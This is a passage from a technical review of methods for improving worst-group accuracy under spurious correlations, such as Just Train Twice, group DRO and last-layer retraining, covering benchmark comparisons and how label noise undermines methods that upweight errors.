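3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
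4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM, and discard the first.

The second network therefore minimises

λ × (the sum of ℓᵢ over the error set) + (the sum of ℓᵢ over the other examples).

The first network has to stop training early, because a network that fits every example has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when T was between 40 and 60 passes and worse with much shorter or longer training. The best settings there were T = 60 and λ = 100 copies, with a strong L2 penalty of 1.0 that also kept the second network from fitting every example. The best settings were one pass and 50 copies on CelebA, and two passes and six copies on the two text datasets.

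The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is the *WILDS* version with sixteen groups.

| Benchmark | ERM | CVaR | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 75.9 (96.0) | 78.0 (91.2) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 64.4 (82.5) | 77.2 (85.1) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
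| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 68.0 (82.0) | 70.2 (80.8) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 60.5 (92.5) | 58.8 (92.5) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It closed 75% of the gap on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below ERM's across the four datasets, and the largest drop was 7.6 points, on CelebA.

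Two of these comparisons make Just Train Twice look better than it is. On CivilComments, group DRO was trained on four groups but tested on sixteen, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels did about as well. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tuned their ERM network more heavily, and it scored only 1.2 points below Just Train Twice.

### What the error set contains

The Waterbirds error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These were 19.1% of the set, so it had about 49/0.191 = 257 images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, which we can use to estimate the other counts. The last two columns show each group's share of the training set before and after making 100 copies of every image in the error set.

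| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

Four fifths of the error set comes from outside the worst group, and more than half is waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Upweighting the error set still lowers the share of training images in which background and bird agree from 95% to about 61%, so the background becomes a poor shortcut.

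Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how much of an error set should come from minority groups. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label for a fraction s of the data, and the first network follows the shortcut except with a small probability ε. The minority share of the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − s) / (εs + (1 − ε)(1 − s)).

With s = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. In Liu and colleagues' error set, the two minority groups made up only about 46%. The formula assumes the network gets 98% of the minority images wrong, but theirs got about half wrong. Even so, 46% is nine times the minority groups' share of the training set.

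The waterbirds on water probably enter the error set because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the training images. Including them helps, since removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the true annotations to upweight only the images whose background doesn't match the bird, worst-group accuracy was just 75.9%. The equivalent test on CelebA gave 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice.

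Which particular images are in the error set matters much less. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. This swap could hardly change the waterbirds on land, since 49 of the 56 were already in the set, but it would have replaced most of the waterbirds on water.

A looser exchange did much more damage. The replacements only had to match on whether the background agreed with the bird, so most of the waterbirds on water were replaced by landbirds on land. The error set is therefore best understood as a crude group detector. Most of its benefit comes from changing the balance of groups and labels rather than from finding especially informative images.

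### Keeping the error set fixed

CVaR also concentrates on high-loss examples, but it reselects them at every step. To see whether the reselection explains its smaller gains, Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set during the second training run, using the second network's own errors. They retuned the other settings for each schedule.

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
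|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates lowered the score substantially, although the decline was not steady. Occasional updates did not lower it, and updating every 50 passes gave a slightly higher score than the standard method's 86.7%.

A likely reason is that examples leave the high-loss set once the network starts to learn them, so they lose their extra weight before the network has learned them well. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that CVaR upweighted rose and fell during training, at times dropping to 20%. With its tuned α of 0.2, CVaR also upweighted 959 images at a time, so the 56 waterbirds on land could make up at most 6% of them. On CelebA, the tuned α was below 0.01, and CVaR upweighted only 13% of the blond men, while the fixed error set included about 95%.

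### The annotations that remain

None of these methods uses group annotations to train the network, but Liu and colleagues used those annotations to choose hyperparameters. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
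|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Every score in the columns tuned on average accuracy is lower than that of plain ERM tuned on worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning on average accuracy usually leads to longer training and a weaker L2 penalty, and example weights lose their effect under those conditions. *SAGE* (2026) accordingly lists Just Train Twice twice in its CelebA comparison, at 81.1% among methods that use annotated validation data and at 40.6% among those that don't. Alloula and colleagues point out that many other methods that nominally need no annotations also rely on annotated validation data.

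Just Train Twice can work with a small validation set. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth, or 60 images. If waterbirds are as common in those 60 images as in training, only about seven show waterbirds on land, so each mistake changes the measured accuracy for that group by about 14 points. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set is 993 photographs, with perhaps nine blond men, yet worst-group accuracy was 82.2%, slightly higher than with the full set.

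Luck evidently plays a part when validation sets are this small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports erratic results with only two validation examples per minority group and concludes that such a set cannot reliably identify the best model.

Annotating a hundred images takes little work, but someone has to know which attribute to annotate. For regression problems, Duchi and Namkoong suggest replacing annotated groups with five equal groups made by sorting the data by the value to be predicted, then choosing the settings with the lowest held-out loss on the worst group. This worked well in their simulations. For large classifiers, Zhai and colleagues tried several selection rules that need no groups, including choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, and found none satisfactory.

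### Finding groups with no annotations at all

Some newer methods also do without the annotated validation set. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with those of methods that use annotations. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Use of group annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
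| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ProME | Tuning and fitting the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |

XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the training data. It then uses each network's confident mistakes on the other half to divide the data into groups for group DRO. Because the network wasn't trained on that half, it can still make these mistakes after fitting its own half perfectly. On CelebA, group DRO did about as well with the inferred groups as with the true ones.

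Garg and colleagues build the groups into the network, which they call a neural classification tree. After a first round of training, they split each class into an easy branch of images the network got right and a hard branch of images it got wrong. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch. The hard branches contained 74% of the waterbirds on land, 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. They choose settings using the worst validation accuracy among the groups the tree predicts.

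The tree did not help on a digit task in which one digit was rare. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, against 93.9% for ERM. Garg and colleagues warn that routing by errors fails if the minority examples are easy to learn, because the first network then makes few mistakes on them. The standard benchmarks don't test this case well, since each contains a shortcut that ERM is known to exploit.

Instead of errors, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) measures how a fully trained network responds to perturbed images, which can work even when no training errors remain. The method flagged about twice as many images as there were in the minority groups, but rebalancing still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the common groups lost only one or two points. Missing a minority example therefore seems to do more harm than upweighting an ordinary one, which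 would also explain why Just Train Twice works with an imprecise error set. The evidence comes from a single training run on one dataset.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks images by how much closer their features are to their own class's average than to any other class's, and splits the training set at the median. On Waterbirds, this ranking scored 90.3%, compared with 86.8% for one based on ERM's losses, but it was not clearly better on CelebA. The ranking may also matter less than it seems, since four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points on Waterbirds but by only 1.3 after the researchers refitted the last layer on annotated validation data.

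Automatically discovered groups can also help people look for failures. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) clusters images using features from a separate pretrained model and the classifier's predictions. The method doesn't need group annotations or labels for these images, so it can propose groups to inspect after a classifier is in use.

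## How much of the gain comes from balancing or retraining the last layer?

Upweighting a model's errors also changes how often each class and group appears in training. Researchers can test whether the errors themselves matter by setting those proportions directly and comparing the results. They can also refit only the last layer of a trained network.

### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues balanced the data by class and by group, using either reweighting or subsampling. For reweighting, they drew each example of class y with probability 1/(K n_y), where K is the number of classes and n_y is the size of class y, and did the same for groups. They tuned all methods, including their ERM baseline, equally heavily. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

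| Method | Group annotations in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
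| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

With this much tuning, Just Train Twice beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average. Its one clear gain was on CivilComments, where class reweighting did almost as well without a first model. Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO, and the whole difference came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

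Class balancing could not do much for Waterbirds, because bird and background match in 95% of the training images of each class, and balancing the classes leaves that share unchanged. Group balancing lowers it to 50%.

On MultiNLI, only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut. Balancing the groups by subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs.

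Group subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for Just Train Twice. It also depended least on regularisation. It lost 1.5 points when the search was restricted to weakly regularised models, while group reweighting lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. This fits the theory that discarding examples can change what an interpolating network learns even when weighting them does not. But group subsampling needs a group annotation for every training example, and all seven methods needed annotated validation data. They lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points when settings were chosen by average accuracy instead.

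### Refitting the last layer

A network's last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image. A network that relies on backgrounds may lack useful features for the birds, or its last layer may give those features too little weight.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) finds that the second explanation fits Waterbirds. A network trained with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on birds against plain grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any minority-group images scored 94% on the grey backgrounds, up from 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

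Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Build a group-balanced set from held-out data, keeping all of the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

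The new layer minimises

the average loss on the balanced set + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where the wⱼ are the layer's weights. The penalty drives many of them to zero. This matters on Waterbirds, where the balanced set has about 500 images and the network has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The method weights every example in the balanced set equally, regardless of how hard it is. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with published results for group DRO.

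| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Refit on held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Refit on reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Refit on training data, with minority groups left out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

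Retraining the last layer on held-out data closed about 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on the other datasets. This method needs group annotations only for the validation set, which has 19,867 photographs in CelebA. Group DRO also needs them for the 162,770 photographs in the training set.

Retraining the last layer on data already used to train the network works less well than using new data, because the network has already fitted the minority examples, so their features differ from those of new minority examples. On CelebA, leaving the minority group out of the first stage and using it only to retrain the last layer raised accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%.

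Fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can also work well without the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation data alone, and it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups in CelebA's validation set, with 182 photographs, so a balanced set contains only 728.

Refitting the last layer cannot make up for missing features. When the Waterbirds network started from random parameters instead of ImageNet-pretrained ones, it reached only 53.9% after refitting.

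### Weighting held-out examples by their errors

Deep feature reweighting still needs group annotations to build its balanced set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the first network's errors instead. They train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the other 20%. The weight of held-out example i is

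μᵢ ∝ exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / n_y,

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example at p̂ = 0.01 gets about 50 times the weight of one from the same class at p̂ = 0.99. The refit minimises

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ(φ) + λ ‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where φ stands for the new last layer's parameters and φ̂ for the old ones. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one. The example weights stay fixed during the refit.

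As with XRM, the network still makes mistakes on the held-out examples after fitting its own training set, so the first stage doesn't need the early stopping that Just Train Twice relies on. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. The first three are better than the published results for Just Train Twice, and the last is 0.6 points worse. On average, the method took 6% longer than ERM, while Just Train Twice took 205% longer.

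Automatic feature reweighting trains without group annotations but uses them to choose γ and λ. It needs few annotations because many values of γ work well. On Waterbirds, five annotated validation images were enough for nearly the full gain. Deep feature reweighting overfitted to the same five images and did worse than ERM.

Part of the gain comes from class balance. With γ = 0, the first network's errors don't affect the weights, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was well above ERM's. The exact formula matters less. Replacing exp(−γ p̂) with the focal factor (1 − p̂)^γ gave 89.3% on Waterbirds.

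On CelebA, the first network's errors did not provide enough information to balance the groups. Blond women are the second-worst group and outnumber blond men by about 16 to one, so much of the extra weight goes to them. Qiu and colleagues also trained a separate network to find weights that balanced the groups as well as possible, using the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance them either. When they balanced the groups using the true annotations, refitting the last layer gave 86%.

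### Other kinds of shift

The four standard benchmarks are a narrow test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They sorted the datasets by the main way the training data differed from the test data. They also balanced the data while training either the feature layers or the final classifier, and measured how much each improved worst-group accuracy over ERM.

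| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helps when the features are good but the last layer uses them badly. It did not help with rare attributes, where the features seem to need improvement, and no form of balancing helped with attributes absent from training.

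In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues withheld all group annotations, so methods designed for groups used classes instead. Most methods that emphasise hard examples did no better than ERM, which averaged 59.9% across the datasets. Just Train Twice averaged 60.1%, focal loss 57.9%, CVaR 57.8% and Learning from Failure 52.9%. Sampling the classes equally gave 64.3%, and retraining the classifier on class-balanced data gave 66.1%.

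CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has a large effect on these averages. Retraining the classifier raised worst-group accuracy on it from 41.7% to 74.6%. This increase makes up 44% of the method's total gain over ERM across all datasets. Without CheXpert, retraining the classifier still averages higher than Just Train Twice (65.3% against 60.1%), and ERM averages 61.5%.

Yang and colleagues also found an easier way to choose models. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the best possible stopping point. Using overall accuracy instead gave an average of 15.0 points below. They caution that higher worst-group accuracy often came with lower precision on the worst class. In a medical test, this would mean that more of the positive results were false alarms.

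The size and position of an object can also make an image hard. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, scaled them to three sizes and pasted them onto either their original background or a random one, in the centre or a corner. This gave 12 groups, and 80% of the training images came from the four easiest. The hard groups had objects of the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds.

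| Method | Easy groups | Medium groups | Hard groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| ERM on equal numbers from all groups | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Just Train Twice lowered accuracy in all three categories. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy on the hard groups by 2.2 points but lowered it somewhat on the others. Training the whole network on balanced data worked best. This fits the pattern for rare attributes, since recognising a small object on an unfamiliar background may require features that ERM has not learned well. (The last row averages the group accuracies that Fatima and colleagues report.)

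### The comparison in October 2026

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare older and newer methods on the original benchmarks, without adding any wrong labels. Their method, POTER, weights the training examples before training starts, and the network then needs only one training run. Example i gets a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where fᵢ is high if the example poorly matches a reference set of annotated validation examples, mainly from minority groups, and τ controls how uneven the weights are.

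Four of the other methods have not been described earlier in this report. CnC starts from a first model's predictions, like Just Train Twice, but trains the second model to give similar features to examples of the same class that the first model treated differently. SSA and GIC infer groups for the training set and then use group DRO. LEIA adapts a model using signals from a preliminary one. The table shows worst-group accuracy and omits a coloured-digit dataset in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

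| Method | Group annotations | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
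| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting, reused training data | Training and validation | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |

Several methods now match group DRO without annotating the training set. On CelebA, the methods that infer groups or match a reference set scored 89% to 90%, while the two that only upweight a first model's errors scored about 82%. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that those errors cannot balance the CelebA groups. CnC also uses a first model's predictions but reached 88.8% by retraining the features.

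The comparison omits simple balancing, and its ERM scores are far below the 85.5% and 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got on Waterbirds and CelebA with heavy tuning. Their group subsampling results, 89.1% and 85.6%, would rank in the middle of the table. The table includes only the weaker version of deep feature reweighting. Differences of a point or two mean little, since automatic feature reweighting scored 90.4% on Waterbirds in this table but 88.3% in another experiment that Jo and colleagues report.

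### Random examples as a control

A more direct test is to fix the class balance, refit the last layer, and vary only how the examples are chosen. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, did this with a method called selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It selects the n held-out examples with the highest total cost:

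D = argmax over sets S of size n of Σ c(f(x), g(x)), summed over the examples x in S.

SELF selects examples by either misclassification or disagreement. The misclassification version selects the examples with the highest cross-entropy loss between the network's prediction and the correct label. The disagreement version selects those with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the fully trained network and a regularised version of it, which is either an early-stopped copy or the same network with dropout. SELF then fine-tunes the existing last layer on the selected examples, drawing equally from each class.

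Selecting errors requires a class label for every held-out example, while selecting disagreements requires labels only for the chosen examples. There were as few as 20 of these, and they always made up less than 3% of the held-out data. Both versions use group annotations for tuning but not for training. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
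|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refit | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Class-balanced refit, all held-out examples | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% | 79.2% |
| SELF, errors | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% | 77.6% |
| SELF, errors of early-stopped model | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| SELF, disagreement with dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
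| SELF, disagreement with early-stopped model | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% | 81.7% |
| Group-balanced refit | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 83.0% |

Refitting the last layer on class-balanced data accounts for most of the improvement, although part of the gain on Waterbirds comes from its validation set, where the backgrounds are evenly split. A refit without class balancing still gave 88.0% there. To avoid needing separate validation data, LaBonte and colleagues also split the ordinary training set, using 95% for class-balanced ERM and 5% for the refit. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on three of the datasets and lowered it on MultiNLI. The method used no group annotations, even for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain why it worked.

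Selecting the worst errors did slightly worse on average than selecting examples at random. It gained 7.2 points on MultiNLI but lost 17.8 on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the worst errors are often the noisiest or most difficult examples, while selecting by disagreement finds uncertain ones. The last layer also could not learn to classify some of the misclassified examples correctly. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the held-out data was as low as 0% after fine-tuning.

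The best selection rule, disagreement with an early-stopped model, beat random selection by 2.5 points on average. Choosing informative examples therefore added roughly that much once training had balanced the classes and refitted the last layer. This estimate is uncertain because each method was run only three times, and the standard deviation for random selection was 6.4 points on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI. The rule gained most on these two datasets, by 3.7 and 5.7 points, and they were also where class balance alone left the largest gap to group balance.

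## What happens when the hard examples are mislabelled?

Methods that upweight examples with high losses or errors can also upweight mislabelled examples. LaBonte and colleagues suspected this when they found that retraining on the worst errors worked no better than retraining on random examples. Other researchers have deliberately flipped labels to measure how much mislabelling harms these methods.

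### The precedent of AdaBoost

AdaBoost trains many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, one after another and combines them. After each one, it raises the weights of the examples that classifier got wrong. An example's weight is proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin under the combined classifier, so an example at m = −5 has about 22,000 times the weight of one at m = 5. Later classifiers may learn the example if its label is correct, but if the label is wrong, the margin becomes more negative as the combined classifier gets better at recognising the true class, and the weight keeps growing.

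In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (2000) compared boosting with two alternatives, including bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and ignores earlier trees' errors. Boosting was the most accurate of the three when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better when there was a lot.

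Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, studied boosters that minimise a convex loss which falls as the margin grows. They proved that for any such booster and any rate of random label noise above zero, there is a simple dataset that the booster learns well without noise but cannot classify better than chance with it, even with early stopping. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, among the losses the theorem covers.

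A convex loss cannot flatten as the margin becomes more negative, so a mislabelled example never loses its influence. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that the logistic loss is safer than AdaBoost's because it grows only linearly on such examples. The paper proposes an algorithm with a non-convex loss, which can level off.

The theorem does not directly apply to neural networks. It concerns specially constructed datasets, and *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) traces the failure to the use of linear classifiers rather than to the loss or the algorithm. But weighting examples by their loss can concentrate weight on mislabelled ones in any model.

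### Counting the wrong labels in an error set

Suppose someone flips 10% of the Waterbirds labels at random, and a first model predicts from the background alone, classifying every bird over land as a landbird and every bird over water as a waterbird. The table shows which images enter the error set.

| Background | Recorded label | Images | In the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | Correct | 4,099 | No |
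| Matches the bird | Flipped | 456 | Yes |
| Does not match the bird | Correct | 216 | Yes |
| Does not match the bird | Flipped | 24 | No |

The error set has 672 images, and 68% of them have the wrong label. It leaves out the 24 minority images with flipped labels because their wrong labels match the background. For example, a waterbird on land that is labelled a landbird looks like an easy example.

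More generally, let η be the noise rate and s the share of images whose background matches the bird. The wrong share of the error set is

ηs / (ηs + (1 − η)(1 − s)).

The wrong share reaches one half when η = 1 − s, so the rarer the minority groups are, the less noise it takes to reach that point. With s = 0.95, the wrong share is 16% at 1% noise, 50% at 5% and 89% at 30%.

Upweighting this error set can teach a network to predict the opposite of what the background suggests. With 50 copies of each image in the set, that rule fits the training labels best. In the enlarged training set, 89% of images are labelled either "waterbird" over land or "landbird" over water, while only 40% have a label that matches the actual bird.

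Something close to this seems to have happened to Just Train Twice in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022). With 30% label noise, its accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.7% on average and 2.7% in the worst group. A network that followed the reversed shortcut exactly would score about 5% and 0%. ERM, trained on the same noisy labels, scored 89.3% and 62.9%.

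### How far the methods fall

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that retrain only the last layer. One was the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples. The other, RAD, fits a heavily regularised last layer, then upweights the examples it misclassifies when fitting a new last layer. The features came from networks trained on clean data, and only the retraining data had noisy labels, whereas Jo and colleagues put the noise in the main training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at four noise rates.

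| Method | Tested by | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| SELF, errors | Stromberg and colleagues | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Jo and colleagues | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
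| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |

SELF fails first, probably because it retrains only on the highest-loss errors, which are the most likely to have wrong labels, whereas RAD also keeps the other examples. On CelebA, however, RAD failed first, falling from 81.8% at 10% noise to 0% at 20%, while SELF stayed near 60% at every noise rate tested. Learning from Failure's results also varied by dataset. In Oh and colleagues' tests, 10% noise left its Waterbirds score at 71.0% but cut its CelebA score from 78.8% to 8.0%.

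The group DRO result is harder to interpret, because Jo and colleagues do not state whether they defined its groups by the true labels or the flipped ones. If they used the flipped labels, then at 30% noise the group recorded as waterbirds on land would contain about 39 real waterbirds and 1,049 landbirds. If they used the true labels, the group would still contain its original 56 waterbirds, with about 17 mislabelled, the same proportion as in every other group. The result therefore does not show how group DRO would do with accurate group annotations.

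Tuning on clean validation data can limit the damage from mislabelled examples. On CivilComments, automatic feature reweighting's score fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% label noise. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning favoured nearly uniform weights, because weighting high-loss examples heavily lowered the validation score. The method's class balancing also helps on that dataset.

### Why a noise-robust first model does not help

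Protecting the first model from label noise is not enough, because an example enters the error set whenever the model's prediction differs from its label. A model that has not fitted the wrong labels will therefore place the mislabelled examples in the error set. In the Waterbirds example, a first model that recognised every bird correctly would select all 480 or so flipped images and none of the correctly labelled minority images.

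Stromberg and colleagues tested this by training RAD's first model with α-loss, which is robust to symmetric noise. That model still selected the minority examples, but as the noise rate rose, mislabelled majority examples outnumbered them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.7% at 10% noise to 46.5% at 20%, which was better than ordinary RAD's 0% at 20% noise but still far below its score on clean data. On coloured digits at 20% noise, the robust loss reduced the score to 47.2%, from 89.5% with ordinary RAD.

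### Selecting by uncertainty

Oh and colleagues changed the selection rule instead. Their method, END, upweights the examples on which the first model's prediction has the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability given to class c. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. It depends only on the prediction, so flipping the recorded label does not change it.

| Image | Probability of recorded label | Loss | Entropy |
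|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land, recorded as a waterbird | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| Waterbird on land, model unsure | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Selecting by loss picks the first image, and selecting by entropy picks the second.

Oh and colleagues compare the examples with the highest losses and those with the highest entropy in a simple linear model with many features. If the noise rate is η, then among the fraction θ of examples with the highest losses, the mislabelled share is at least min(1, η/θ), apart from an error that shrinks as the number of features grows. At 10% noise, nearly all of the top 5% of examples by loss are mislabelled, as are at least half of the top 20%. Among the examples with the highest entropy, the mislabelled share is at most η.

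In practice, this can fail in two ways. The network may memorise wrong labels, which makes it unsure about those examples during training, or it may be confidently wrong about minority examples, which gives them low entropy. To prevent memorisation, END trains the first model with the loss 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the model's score has size 2p(1 − p), so an example at p = 0.01 has a gradient of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

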